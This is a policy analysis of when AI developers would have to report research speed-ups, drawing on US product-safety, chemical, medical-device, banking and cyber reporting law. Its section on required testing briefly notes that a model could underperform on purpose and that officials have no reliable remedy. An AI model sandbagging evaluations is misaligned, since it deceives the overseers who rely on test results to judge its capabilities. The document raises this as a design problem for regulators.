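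The Commission's regulations, 16 CFR Part 1115, set time limits for reporting "immediately". A company has 24 hours to report once it has information that clearly meets the test. If the information is ambiguous, the company may investigate, normally for no more than 10 days. After that, the Commission treats the company as having received and considered everything that a diligent investigation would have found. Five days is ordinarily the longest reasonable time for information to reach the chief executive. Weekends and holidays don't count towards these periods.

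The Commission also treats a company as having information once an employee who can appreciate its significance receives it. It deems the company to know what a reasonable person in its position would know, including what it would have learned by taking due care to check complaints. A manufacturer that leaves complaint letters unread is therefore treated as knowing their contents. None of the AI texts has an express constructive-knowledge standard like this.

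Such a strict rule could make companies afraid to report doubtful cases, because a report might look like an admission of a defect. The regulations reduce that fear by letting a company deny in the report that its information shows a defect. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) also advises against waiting for certainty and states that even the first information about a possible hazard may trigger the duty to report.

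Two appeals court decisions show how expensive a late report can become. In *United States v. Mirama Enterprises* (2004), which concerned juicers that broke apart in use, the court held that the company committed a separate violation for each potentially dangerous unit it failed to report. In *United States v. Spectrum Brands* (2019), which concerned coffee pots whose handles came off, another court held that the duty continues until the company informs the Commission, so a company can't escape by staying silent until the time limit for a lawsuit has passed.

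Section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act has the same trigger for companies that make, process or distribute chemicals, but it often applies to a different kind of evidence. A laboratory study in rats can be reportable even if the chemical has never harmed a person. Section 8(e) is closer than product safety law to the reporting of AI capabilities, because in both cases the important facts often come from the company's own tests. Section 8(e) doesn't require companies to run those tests, so a company can avoid the duty to report by not testing.

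In 1991, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) offered companies reduced penalties, capped at $1 million each, if they searched their files and submitted overdue information. Together, more than 100 companies submitted more than 10,000 studies and reports. Some of these were probably never reportable, since the cap gave companies a reason to submit anything doubtful. Even so, many companies had apparently either read "substantial risk" narrowly or not thought about it at all.

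The delay can also last decades. In 2005 the chemical company DuPont agreed to pay a $10.25 million penalty and spend $6.25 million on environmental projects, without admitting that it had broken the law. The EPA alleged, among other things, that DuPont had failed to report evidence from 1981 that PFOA, a chemical used to make non-stick coatings, had passed from a pregnant worker to her fetus. DuPont had held that result for more than 20 years, and for most of that time nobody outside the company could have known to ask for it.

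### The Gree dehumidifiers

The best-documented late report under section 15(b) concerns dehumidifiers made by Gree Electric Appliances, a large manufacturer in Zhuhai, China. Its subsidiary Gree USA sold them to American retailers. The companies later agreed that the Justice Department's *Statement of Facts* (2021) was true, so neither they nor the government disputes the dates.

On 26 July 2012 Charley Loh, Gree USA's chief executive, watched a video of a burning dehumidifier. He forwarded it as "urgent" and noted that this was the third report of a Gree appliance catching fire since about June. On 4 September he wrote that tests of his warehouse stock showed all the units could burn, and said he planned to inform the CPSC. Six days later he warned the head of the parent company that people who withheld such information could face criminal prosecution, but he received no reply.

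A manager from Gree's Hong Kong subsidiary came to California on 19 September for a meeting that the participants agreed to record. He explained that the compressors could overheat and ignite the plastic, which did not meet the fire-resistance standard. He then proposed delaying any recall for six to nine months to protect sales, reasoning that cool weather would prevent most fires until then. Loh threatened twice more that month to report the defects on his own, but did not.

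More reports of fires arrived in October. An independent laboratory confirmed the overheating on 5 November, and by the end of that month a lawyer had advised Loh to tell the Commission immediately about all the reported fires. From September to December, Gree USA sold at least 36,149 more defective dehumidifiers for about $4 million.

The companies first notified the Commission in March 2013. According to Justice Department prosecutors in *Government's Objections to Presentence Report and Sentencing Memorandum* (2024), the first report mentioned none of the defects, and a fuller one in April described the dehumidifiers as safe for their intended use. Loh's two companies had sold another 285,596 units between January and April. They stopped selling in June, and a recall of more than 2.2 million units followed in September.

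Under the regulations, the report was due much earlier. If the July video was ambiguous enough to justify an investigation, ten working days from 26 July ended on 9 August, and the report was due the next day. Gree could have argued that finding the cause of a fire takes longer, but only until 4 September at the latest, when Loh had the warehouse results and plainly believed them. The trigger in Moran's bill would therefore have started the reporting period less than a month after the stricter trigger in section 15(b), while the actual delay lasted months. A better definition of knowledge would have helped Gree's customers little, because the people involved knew they had a duty to report and decided to delay.

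The civil case ended in March 2016 with a penalty of $15.45 million. In the CPSC's *Settlement Agreement*, the staff charged that Gree had both "actual and presumed knowledge", and Gree admitted no violation. The *Statement of Commissioner Joseph P. Mohorovic* (2016) notes that Gree was the first alleged violator to reach the statutory maximum per violation. Yet the penalty came to about $6 for each of the roughly 2.5 million dehumidifiers at issue, which had sold for at least $170. Loh had estimated in 2012 that a recall could cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so a delay that avoided even a modest part of that cost would have saved Gree more than the penalty.

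The criminal case was more severe but much slower. In October 2021 the companies agreed to a $91 million resolution, which counted the earlier civil penalty towards the total. They admitted reporting the fires about six months late and the defects about nine months late, according to the Justice Department's *Gree Appliance Companies Charged with Failure to Report Dangerous Dehumidifiers*. Gree USA pleaded guilty to a felony and was fined $500,000 in April 2023. That November a jury convicted Loh and Simon Chu, the company's chief administrative officer, of failing to report and of conspiring to defraud the Commission.

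In June 2025 a judge sentenced Chu to 38 months in prison and Loh to 40. Prosecutors had asked for ten years for Loh. Chu and Loh were the first executives tried and convicted for failing to report under the Act, and both appealed (Cooley, *First Ever Sentencing of Corporate Executives for Failure to Report*, 2025). The sentencing came nearly 13 years after the video. By then the recalled dehumidifiers had been linked to more than 450 fires, and the Commission had warned that four deaths might be connected to them.

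The civil proceeding required only knowledge that a reasonable company would have had, whereas the criminal charge required a knowing and willful failure to report. Prosecutors could meet the higher standard because Loh had written down what he knew and the meeting was on tape. Few companies leave such a clear record, so civil penalties would probably apply to far more late reports than prosecutions could.

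Gree is no longer the only company to have faced criminal charges. In April 2026, Royal Sovereign, a New Jersey appliance company, received an $8 million criminal fine for failing to report air conditioners allegedly linked to more than 40 fires and one death, according to 100percentbronx's *New Jersey Company Sentenced for Failing to Report Dangerously Defective Air Conditioners* (2026).

### Medical devices and trends

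Medical device manufacturers must report some malfunctions that hurt nobody. For example, if an infusion pump delivers ten times the right dose during a test, the manufacturer must report the malfunction within 30 days if a recurrence would be likely to kill or seriously injure a patient. Moran's bill has a similar near-miss provision, but the device rule applies regardless of why nobody was hurt.

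Under Part 803 of the device regulations, a manufacturer generally becomes aware of a reportable event when any of its employees does, so the reporting period can start when a sales representative hears about an injury in casual conversation. The manufacturer must also gather the information it can reasonably obtain, for example by contacting the hospital or testing the returned device.

A manufacturer has five days to report when it must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health. The five days start when the need to act becomes known to someone who supervises technical or regulatory staff, or someone whose duties include handling reports of harm. Under the regulation, that knowledge may come from "any trend analysis". For example, a chart showing that catheter cracks have tripled since a change of supplier may start the five days, even though a single crack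 may look like bad luck. Of the rules compared here, this one comes closest to covering a danger that appears gradually in a company's own figures.

Under-reporting has still been common. The General Accounting Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, found in 1986 that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) received reports of less than 1 percent of hospitals' device problems. Hospitals had no legal duty to report then, but Congress imposed one in 1990. Manufacturers already had a duty to report when EndoVascular Technologies sold a device for repairing weakened arteries in the late 1990s and early 2000s. The company told the FDA about 172 malfunctions, about 6 percent of the total, and withheld the other 2,628. It pleaded guilty in 2003 and agreed to pay $92.4 million.

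More recent figures are better. *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers to the US Food and Drug Administration* (Everhart et al., 2025) examined about 4.4 million reports from 2019 to 2022. About 71 percent arrived on time and about 14 percent arrived late, most of these more than 180 days after the manufacturer learned of the event. The rest had missing or invalid dates. The study could measure lateness only from the date each manufacturer said it learned of the event, so a company that misstated that date could appear punctual. The data also exclude events that manufacturers never reported.

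### Banks and defensive reporting

Regulations under the Bank Secrecy Act require a bank to report when it has "reason to suspect" wrongdoing, which is a low threshold. A transaction with no apparent lawful purpose is enough if the bank knows of no reasonable explanation for it, even if the bank hasn't identified a crime.

A bank may face large penalties for failing to file a report, but if it files, it is protected from lawsuits by the customer, who isn't allowed to know that the report exists. A cautious compliance officer will therefore usually file, even when the transaction is probably innocent.

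Financial institutions filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year. The Bank Policy Institute, a lobbying group for large banks, surveyed 19 of its members. In 2017, those banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed more than 640,000 reports, or about one for every 25 alerts. At the median bank, law enforcement followed up on about 4 percent of reports.

That figure probably makes the reports look less useful than they are. The group wants lighter rules, and investigators can search the government's database of reports without contacting the bank. The congressional auditor, now called the Government Accountability Office, surveyed staff at six federal law enforcement agencies and estimated that 72 percent had used Bank Secrecy Act reports in investigations between 2015 and 2018. But those reports include routine records of large cash transactions as well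 as suspicious activity reports, and a report that turns up in a search does not necessarily help solve the case. Nobody has published a reliable figure for how many suspicious activity reports lead to a conviction.

The economist Előd Takáts, in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011), explained how higher penalties can make such a system less informative. If a bank faces a large fine for every suspicious transaction it misses, it reports nearly everything, and officials can no longer tell which transactions the bank itself found worrying. The theory depends on officials having too little time to investigate every report, which is the case at 12,600 reports a day.

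Banks rely on software to find suspicious transactions, as AI companies do to monitor their agents. Under federal examiners' guidance, an automated alert doesn't by itself start the 30-day reporting period. The period starts when the bank, through its review or otherwise, has reason to suspect the activity. Under the guidance, the review should be prompt. This gives banks time to discard false alarms, but a bank could also delay the start by leaving alerts unread if nothing else required it to read them.

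The separate duty to monitor transactions closes most of that gap. In October 2024 TD Bank pleaded guilty to federal charges and agreed to pay about $3 billion in penalties. From January 2018 to April 2024, its monitoring system left out about 92 percent of its transaction volume, worth some $18.3 trillion. Officials did not need to prove what the bank suspected about each transaction, because failing to monitor them was itself an offence. The AI Incident Reporting Act has no equivalent requirement to test for the abilities it lists.

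### "Reasonably believes" in the 2022 cyber law

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) uses the same wording as Moran's trigger, but it offers no experience with that wording yet because no company has had to report under it. The duty takes effect only through a final rule from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which has not published one.

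Congress passed the law in March 2022 and gave CISA two years to propose a rule and 18 more months to finish it. CISA published its proposal in April 2024, missed the October 2025 deadline for the final rule, and then set a target of May 2026. According to Hunton's *CISA Plans to Finalize Cyber Incident Reporting Regulations in September 2026* (2026), a lapse in the Department of Homeland Security's funding forced the agency to postpone public meetings from the spring to June, when more than 1,200 people took part. CISA moved its target to September and missed that date as well.

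The agency sent the final rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026. It was still under review on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026), and its final terms and starting date were unknown. The National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) gives early 2027 as the expected starting date, nearly five years after Congress passed the law. Moran's bill allows 180 days for regulations that would have to define events far less familiar than cyber incidents.

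Much of the delay came from disagreement over whom and what the rule should cover. CISA estimated that its proposal would cover about 316,000 organizations, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). Companies objected that the definition of an incident would flood the agency with reports of minor events and that they would have to report the same attack to several regulators. Mondaq's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026) attributes the delay to this opposition. There are far fewer AI developers, so a dispute over coverage might be shorter, but they could object just as strongly to the definitions.

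CISA's explanation of its 2024 proposal is useful for interpreting Moran's bill. The agency declined to define "reasonably believes", which it considered dependent on the circumstances. It accepted that a company may need some preliminary analysis before it can form a belief, but expected this to take hours rather than days in most cases. It also expected technical experts, not executives, to form the belief. On that approach, a researcher's well-supported conclusion would start the reporting period even if a safety committee had not yet reviewed it. The explanation doesn't bind a court or the Commerce Department, and the final rule may depart from it.

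Under the law's other deadline, a company that pays a ransom must report within 24 hours of the payment, even if the underlying attack would not otherwise be reportable. Congress did not need to tie this deadline to the company's belief, because a company knows when it has paid a ransom.

CISA would enforce the duty mainly by requesting information, issuing subpoenas and going to court. Infosecurity Magazine's *US* (2026) reports that the proposal would require companies to keep records of a reported incident for two years. Investigators could use those records to check when staff first saw the evidence, but records of an incident that a company never reported would be harder to find.

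### Applying this experience to AI research

Some of these rules would work much the same way for AI because they don't depend on the technology involved. They attribute an expert's knowledge to the company, let a company report without admitting anything, and treat the duty to report as continuing until the report arrives. The cyber law is a particularly close match for theft of model weights, since that theft is a cyber incident with a date, an intruder and usually some trace in the records.

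An excessive volume of reports, as in banking, is less of a worry for AI. If ten developers each filed one report a week, Commerce would receive 520 a year, about as many as financial institutions file every hour. Officials could read them all, but developers could still bury an important finding among trivial ones in a long report, and Commerce would need staff able to recognize it.

The analogy is much weaker for a speed-up in research. A dehumidifier fire is easy to recognize and gives investigators a fixed point from which to work backwards, but a steady speed-up includes no such event. The product safety rule that first information can trigger the duty to report works because that information usually concerns a definite fault. Under the same rule, an AI company might have had to report its research speed-up years ago, when someone first noticed that a model saved time.

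Suppose AI makes a laboratory's research 2 percent faster every month, and the law requires a report once the total gain reaches 25 percent. The laboratory passes that point during the twelfth month. If its estimates can be off by 10 percentage points either way, it might measure a gain of 25 percent when the true figure is anywhere from 15 percent (about month 7) to 35 percent (about month 15). Honest companies with identical progress could therefore report eight months apart. Ten working days of investigation would do little to narrow that range, since even METR's eleven-week assessment of Anthropic left a wide margin of error.

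Trend analysis for medical devices would be hard to apply to AI companies because it depends on a stable expected rate. A manufacturer that sells 10,000 pumps a year can estimate how many will fail and investigate if twice as many do. AI companies have no such rate, because hiring and new chips also speed up their research, and the companies change which projects they work on from month to month.

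The constructive-knowledge standard is similarly hard to apply to AI developers. The CPSC can ask what a reasonable appliance maker would have done because thousands of companies handle complaints in broadly similar ways and testing laboratories follow published standards. Perhaps a dozen companies train the most capable AI models, and they have no agreed method for measuring research speed. A court deciding what a careful developer would have known could compare the defendant with only a handful of competitors, whose internal practices are mostly secret.

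Outsiders also supply much of the evidence under the older laws. Gree's customers and their insurers reported fires, and the Commission could buy a dehumidifier in a shop and test it. Hospitals now report deaths to the FDA independently of the manufacturer. Even in DuPont's case, people could eventually test water and blood for the chemical. If an AI company's research speeds up because of a model it has never released, there is no product for customers to complain about or officials to test. Only the company holds the evidence, and an investigator arriving two years later might find that nobody had recorded how long the work took before the model existed.

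## Whether the duty should depend on what the developer knows or believes

Since a developer holds nearly all the evidence about its own research, a legislature can either wait for the developer to recognize a speed-up or require it to look for one. Moran's bill takes the first approach, and the duty to report begins only when the developer knows or reasonably believes that the speed-up has occurred and could have serious consequences.

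### Arguments for a knowledge trigger

The case for such a trigger has four premises:

1. A developer can't report what it doesn't know.
2. A penalty is fair only if the developer had notice that it was breaking the law.
3. The developer understands its models better than any official does.
4. If mere suspicion triggered the duty, officials would receive more reports than they could use.

If all four are right, the duty should begin with knowledge or a well-founded belief.

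A developer can't report an event it hasn't noticed, so a deadline that expires before a careful company could have noticed the event is harsh and pointless. This is a good reason to start a seven-day deadline when the developer knows of the event. It is a poor reason to let the developer remain ignorant, because a law can also require people to find things out. Many countries, for example, make drivers have their brakes tested whether or not they suspect a fault. A law can also fix a reporting date in advance, as it does for tax returns, and then the duty needs no trigger.

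Courts insist on fair notice of what the law requires, but in civil cases they often don't require that a person knew the facts. A driver whose speedometer reads too low, for example, still has to pay the speeding fine. The argument for requiring knowledge is stronger when the law is vague. In *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court accepted that a knowledge requirement can make up for some vagueness. The phrase "materially accelerate" is vague, but a numerical threshold would fix that more directly than a knowledge requirement.

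Congress could also make the developer's state of mind affect the penalty instead of the duty to report. A developer would then have to report regardless of what it believed, but would pay little or nothing for a late report if it had no reasonable way of knowing. This would take little redrafting, since the House text of Moran's bill already lists "the degree of culpability" among the penalty factors.

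Developers understand their models best because they see logs and test results that outsiders don't. That is a reason to make them do the reporting, but not to let them report only what they consider important. Critics already doubt how much developers disclose voluntarily. In a September letter to Senate leaders, ARI (2026) and other advocacy groups wrote that AI companies "have not been fully transparent about loss-of-control incidents" involving unreleased models. The letter doesn't identify the incidents.

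Too many reports are less of a concern for AI than for banking because there are so few developers. Supplemental reports are a more likely burden, since Moran's bill requires one whenever "additional material information" becomes available, and developers keep learning more about a capability as it grows. If ten developers each had five covered models, and filed a separate monthly supplement for each model on cyberattacks, weapons and AI research, Commerce would receive 1,800 supplements a year, or about seven every working day. A knowledge trigger would not reduce that number, because it applies only to the first report.

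### Arguments against it

Under a knowledge trigger, a developer can avoid the duty by not testing whether its model speeds up research. Companies have other reasons to test their models, such as impressing investors and following their own safety policies, so few would stop testing altogether. They could more easily choose tests that are unlikely to give a clear answer. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, has called for measures that change companies' incentives "in what they're testing", according to Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*.

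A knowledge trigger is also harder on companies that let outsiders examine them. When Anthropic gave METR's staff eleven weeks to study its research, Anthropic gained evidence that would make it hard to claim ignorance. A competitor that progressed just as fast but invited nobody would have less to report. This hardly matters if reporting takes little effort, but if a report might delay a product, the trigger discourages the kind of outside study that has produced the best public evidence so far.

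A developer can hide what it believes more easily than it can hide data. AI companies can't run experiments without logs, so the data will usually exist, but a manager can draw the conclusion in a meeting without minutes or ask staff not to put estimates of the speed-up in writing. Moran's bill lets the Secretary inspect records but doesn't require developers to keep any, though Commerce could probably add that requirement by regulation. Engineers need to share figures to do their jobs, so a company can't keep everything out of its files, but a written statement of the conclusion is the record most likely to be missing. Its absence would matter much less if the trigger were based on facts.

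Officials would also have to prove when a belief began, because the penalty grows every day. If emails show only that managers formed the belief at some point between 1 and 22 March, the penalty could vary by up to $42 million. Courts can infer a belief from what people saw and did, and a civil case requires only that a fact be more likely than not. But officials will often be unable to prove an exact date, and a company can use that doubt to argue for the latest plausible one.

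The objection to the additional belief required by the AI-research clause is that a developer may not know enough to judge national security. Suppose a company finds that a model has made its research 20 percent faster and thinks this is unimportant. Officials might know that four competitors reported the same thing in the same month, and that a foreign intelligence service has broken into the company's network. The company knows neither fact, so it may reasonably but wrongly believe that nothing serious could follow.

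The condition will rarely excuse the leading companies, because they have spoken publicly about the danger. It mainly excuses developers that have thought little about the danger, and officials may have the most reason to ask about those developers' models. Congress could remove the words about what the developer "knows, or reasonably believes" from the clause and keep the requirement that the developments "could have serious implications". The general trigger would still protect a developer that had not noticed the speed-up.

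### The price of a late report

A report that arrives 60 days late could cost $120 million under Moran's bill, at the maximum of $2 million a day, and $60 million under the FRONTIER Act, at $1 million a day. Moran's bill lets the Secretary assess a penalty after a hearing. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act, the Attorney General, or a state attorney general who has opted in, has to sue for it.

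How much these sums would hurt a company depends on its size. The table uses the FRONTIER Act's minimum revenues for "large" and "very large" developers, which the bill measures over three years, and adds a hypothetical company with revenue of $50 billion a year.

| Developer's revenue over three years | $120 million penalty | $60 million penalty |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million ("large" minimum) | 240% of revenue | 120% of revenue |
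| $5 billion ("very large" minimum) | 2.4% | 1.2% |
| $150 billion (hypothetical) | 0.08% | 0.04% |

The penalty for the same delay could ruin a young company but be a minor expense for a very large one. The hypothetical company takes in $120 million in about 21 hours. A maximum penalty set as a percentage of revenue would affect companies more evenly, though a laboratory inside a larger corporation could then dispute whose revenue counts.

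A small penalty can still work if the company gains little by staying silent. Reporting takes little more than staff time, but officials might act on the information. ARI's August blueprint claims that the Trump administration regularly prevents releases of frontier models under criteria it hasn't specified. If that is right, a developer has reason to fear that a report will delay its next product. Suppose a new model would raise the hypothetical company's revenue by 10 percent. Each week of delay would cost it about $96 million, so nine days' delay would cost as much as the maximum penalty for reporting 60 days late.

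A company that has already missed the deadline may also have a financial reason to stay silent. If it reports 60 days late, it risks a $120 million penalty. If it says nothing and officials find out on day 600, it risks $1.2 billion. Silence therefore has the lower expected cost whenever the chance of discovery is below 10 percent. More generally, if a company is *d* days late and expects any discovery to come on day *T*, reporting is cheaper only when the probability of discovery is above *d*/*T*. These calculations assume that Commerce would impose the maximum penalty either way.

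A guaranteed penalty discount would change this. If a company that came forward voluntarily paid only a tenth of the maximum, staying silent would be cheaper only when the chance of discovery was below 1 percent. Moran's bill requires the Secretary to consider "any good faith effort to comply", but it doesn't guarantee a specific reduction, so a company's lawyers couldn't rely on one.

### Protections for a developer that reports

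The protections in Moran's bill make an early report safer than a late one, because officials may still use a report to enforce the reporting duty. The report must give the date or approximate period when the developer discovered the information, so a late report can be the main evidence that the developer reported late.

The bill's ban on using reports as evidence also covers material that a company creates "for the sole purpose" of preparing its report. Without the word "sole", a company could investigate an accident, claim it did so to prepare a report, and withhold the results from the people the accident hurt. Because of that word, a court should refuse protection if engineers also used the investigation to repair the fault. Companies would probably then ask their lawyers to run a separate inquiry for the report, and the lawyers' files might contain the clearest account of what happened.

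A more awkward provision forbids governments to use reported information "to regulate" the developer. Suppose ten reports show that the rules for AI research miss most of what matters. Commerce would want to rewrite them, but a developer could object that the department was using its report to regulate it. The exception for preventing risks to national security might answer this objection, but only after a lawsuit. ARI's blueprint does the opposite, letting findings from disclosures tighten a developer's reporting obligations and inform the next safety standards. That makes the information more useful but also gives developers more reason to keep their reports brief.

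Despite its heading, the bill's section on "good-faith reporting" doesn't expressly protect a developer whose honest first report turns out to be wrong, though it does allow for incomplete first reports. ARI proposes protecting developers that correct their own filing errors in good faith and never penalizing a developer solely for a truthful disclosure. Congress could add both rules to Moran's bill without changing the knowledge trigger.

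### Nine designs and one speed-up

Suppose a developer starts using a new model internally on 1 February 2027, and the developer's research projects soon take half as long. By 1 March its records contain enough data to show this, but nobody looks at them. On 20 April a researcher analyses the data and concludes that the model is responsible. The developer plans to release the model in September.

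The table shows when officials would first hear about the speed-up under different designs, if each were in force and applied to AI research. Quarterly filings are due on 31 March and verifiers' reports on 30 June. The table also assumes that a test required before internal use is finished on 1 February, with its result due within seven days.

| Design | First information | What officials receive |
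|---|---|---|
| Moran's bill as introduced | 27 April, if the developer also holds the belief about national security | A description of the speed-up |
| Objective test of the facts, with 72 hours to report | 23 April, or 4 March if unread records count | A description of the speed-up |
| Presumption of knowledge at a 25% time saving | 27 April | The measured saving |
| Duty to evaluate before internal use | 8 February | A test result |
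| FRONTIER Act risk summary | 31 March | A summary of catastrophic risks from internal use |
| FRONTIER Act verifier | 30 June | An outside opinion on the developer's safety practices |
| ARI quarterly disclosure | 31 March | Figures on automated research and human review |
| ARI material-change filing | 26 April | Measures of the gain and the developer's response |
| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act | During testing before the September release, if officials ask | The developer's figures on how it used AI to build the model |

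The best information isn't available on the earliest dates. A test on 1 February can only predict that a model will help with research. The researcher's analysis, which shows what happened to the company's projects, comes eleven weeks later.

### Changes to the trigger

An objective test of the facts would catch a company that dismissed strong evidence, but it works badly if nobody has read the evidence. A company could avoid the duty by leaving records unread if unread records don't count. Counting them would put the deadline in the example on 4 March, almost seven weeks before anyone at the company knows anything. A legislature could give developers a fixed time to review their research data, such as 30 days after the end of each month, and treat the facts as known after that. In the example, the data available on 1 March would be treated as known by the end of March.

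A numerical presumption keeps belief as the legal test but shifts the burden of proof. The law would presume that a developer believed its model had materially accelerated research once the developer's own measurements showed, say, a 25 percent saving in time. The developer could rebut this by showing that it had good reason to distrust the figure, such as a faulty clock in the test software. Officials would receive a number they could compare across companies.

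Developers could try to stay just below the threshold by measuring several times and keeping only the lowest result. If the true saving is exactly 25 percent and errors are as likely to be high as low, one measurement has a 50 percent chance of falling below the threshold. The lowest of three independent measurements has a chance of almost 88 percent. The rule would therefore have to cover every measurement or require an average. It would also not reach a company that took no measurements, so a separate duty to evaluate is needed.

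A duty to evaluate would require developers to run specified tests at specified times, such as before using a model internally and every three months afterwards. Of the changes described here, this one deals most directly with deliberate ignorance. It would also give officials a series of results in which they could see gradual change. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan et al., 2026) recommends that companies and third parties start tracking measures of research automation with government support. A legal duty would go further, because a company couldn't stop testing when the results became inconvenient.

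A model's score on a required test depends on how much effort the developer puts into the test. A model that completes 20 percent of the test projects with basic software might complete 45 percent with better tools and more computing time. A developer could use the basic software, report 20 percent and comply with the letter of the law. A model could also perform badly on purpose. Officials can reduce the risk of weak testing by specifying the tools and repeating some tests themselves, but they have no reliable remedy for deliberate underperformance by the model. They could at least compare the test score with how much the developer relies on the model in its own research.

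### Reports on a fixed schedule

A periodic duty depends much less on what the developer believes because reports are due on a fixed schedule. The FRONTIER Act would require quarterly summaries of risk from internal use, so even a developer with nothing alarming to report would have to describe its assessment.

But the summaries could easily omit faster research, because a developer could conclude that doubling the pace of research created no catastrophic risk as the bill defines it. The developer also chooses which details to include. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock and Mehta, 2026) analyses the benefits and limits of disclosing different categories of information, partly to guide private periodic reports of this kind. The bill lets the Under Secretary prescribe the format of submissions, so regulations could make such categories required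 headings.

ARI's August 2026 blueprint explicitly proposes reporting on research automation. It covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with at least 10^26 operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. They would file confidential figures every quarter in four broad categories. The figures would include the share of computing power devoted to autonomous work in each category, which an auditor can check against company records. The developer's own estimates, such as how many hours of human research its AI systems had replaced, would only supplement these figures.

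Each filing would also describe how well people supervise the work. The blueprint considers oversight meaningful only if a supervisor can still assess the volume of AI output. An engineer who has to approve 2,000 results in an eight-hour day has about 14 seconds for each, so a company could truthfully claim that a person approved every result even if nobody had properly checked any of them. Developers would therefore report what share of autonomous outputs people actually examined. The public would receive summaries only in the category for safety, evaluation and oversight.

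Under this design, officials could see research becoming more automated before the developer had decided whether the change was important, though they might not see whether research was getting faster. Developers should report totals as well as shares, because shares alone can mislead. If a company uses 20 of its 100 units of computing power for autonomous research in one quarter and 30 of 200 in the next, the share falls from 20 to 15 percent although the amount has risen by half. A company could also make work look less autonomous by having an employee click "approve" between steps, which is why the figures on human review are important.

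A change can be almost three months old by the time a quarterly report describes it. ARI would therefore also require a filing within four business days of a material change in research automation. The text of its proposal starts the count at the discovery of the change, but the table starts it at the change itself. In the example, the table's rule could make the filing due on 5 February, when the company would have had no data to analyse. Counting from discovery is more sensible, but it brings back a knowledge trigger, along with arguments about what is "material". The quarterly filing limits this problem, because a developer that ignored a change could delay the figures only until the next quarterly filing.

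ARI based its design on the reports that public companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Since 2023 the SEC has required these companies to disclose a cyberattack within four business days of determining that it is material, and to make that determination without unreasonable delay. A similar requirement to decide promptly would be a useful addition to any AI law that lets a developer investigate before reporting. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes extending the SEC's reports to AI incidents. The proposal focuses on "material impacts – not abstract capabilities", so investors might not learn that research had sped up until it affected the business. SEC filings are also public, whereas ARI's reports would be confidential and could contain details that a competitor would want.

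In October, ARI proposed a framework that would require companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*.

ARI's August blueprint would penalize knowingly false statements and failure to keep required records. To punish a false statement, officials would still have to prove that the developer knew it was false, but they would have a specific figure to check. Under Moran's bill, they may have no statement from the developer to check.

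### Outside verifiers

The FRONTIER Act would require very large developers to hire a licensed "independent verification organization". The verifier would judge whether a developer's safety practices were adequate, including for internal use, and would report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. It could see unredacted records and interview staff, and it would have to describe any material limit on its access. The developer's beliefs would matter little, because the verifier could read a dashboard that the developer had never opened.

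The government would get an expert opinion instead of the developer's account, but the first one might take a long time. The Under Secretary has 180 days to write the licensing rules. Developers then have up to a year after the first suitable verifier is licensed, plus up to six months for the initial report. Officials could therefore wait about two years even if they licensed a verifier the day the rules were ready. If no organization qualified, the duty would never start. ARI argues that no healthy market of verifiers exists today and wants government examiners to do the work first.

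Verifiers might also be too friendly to the companies that hire them. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that AI safety claims still depend entirely on evaluations by companies or vendors they have chosen. The FRONTIER Act would still let developers choose their evaluators, although it requires rules on conflicts of interest. Anthropic's proposed bill would, according to Truthout, let AI companies pay the evaluators who decide whether there are grounds to halt a model. ARI would pass fees through a fund run by the regulator, cap the share of a verifier's revenue that comes from one developer, and eventually have the government assign a second verifier.

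A verifier would have a strong reason to be strict, because it could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy. But that rule might instead lead verifiers to write very long reports, since they would be less likely to lose their licences if they listed every conceivable weakness than if they picked out the important ones. And because a verifier's subject is catastrophic risk, its report might mention a speed-up in research only as background.

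Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, could become its chair again now that Democrats have won the Senate. In October she proposed a framework that combines continuous testing by government and independent experts with audits and incident reports. Testers and auditors would have the access they need to assess risks, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. The incidents she lists include dangerous cyber capabilities and loss of control but not faster AI research.

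The FRONTIER Act also has a simpler way to avoid relying on what the company believes. It would let any member of the public submit a confidential report of a critical safety incident. The provision does not exclude employees, so an engineer could report what she had seen even if her managers disagreed. But the Under Secretary must review developers' reports and only "may" review the public's, and an engineer without protection from dismissal might not submit one.

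### Disclosure on request

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* (2026) has no knowledge trigger and no deadline. It concerns the agreements under which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent agency, tests frontier models before release. The director could not enter into such an agreement unless the developer promised to disclose, on request, how much AI had helped build the model. The bill's examples of what officials could request are figures the company keeps in the ordinary course of business, an estimate of how much AI work took place without human review, and the method behind that estimate. Officials would also have to test whether the model could do AI research autonomously.

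This would give officials both the developer's history of using AI and their own test of the new model. If the new model scored well and the previous model had done much of the work of building it, they would have reason to expect the next model sooner. They could ask even if the developer considered the answer unimportant. NIST would also have to assess trends in these capabilities, so it could compare what different companies told it.

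The design could fail if officials didn't know when to ask. It could also miss the most important models, because the agreements concern testing before deployment, and a developer might use a model for a year without planning to release it. A company that kept no figures couldn't provide them, although officials could still ask it for an estimate. The bill sets no penalty for refusing, so the remedy would depend on the agreement.

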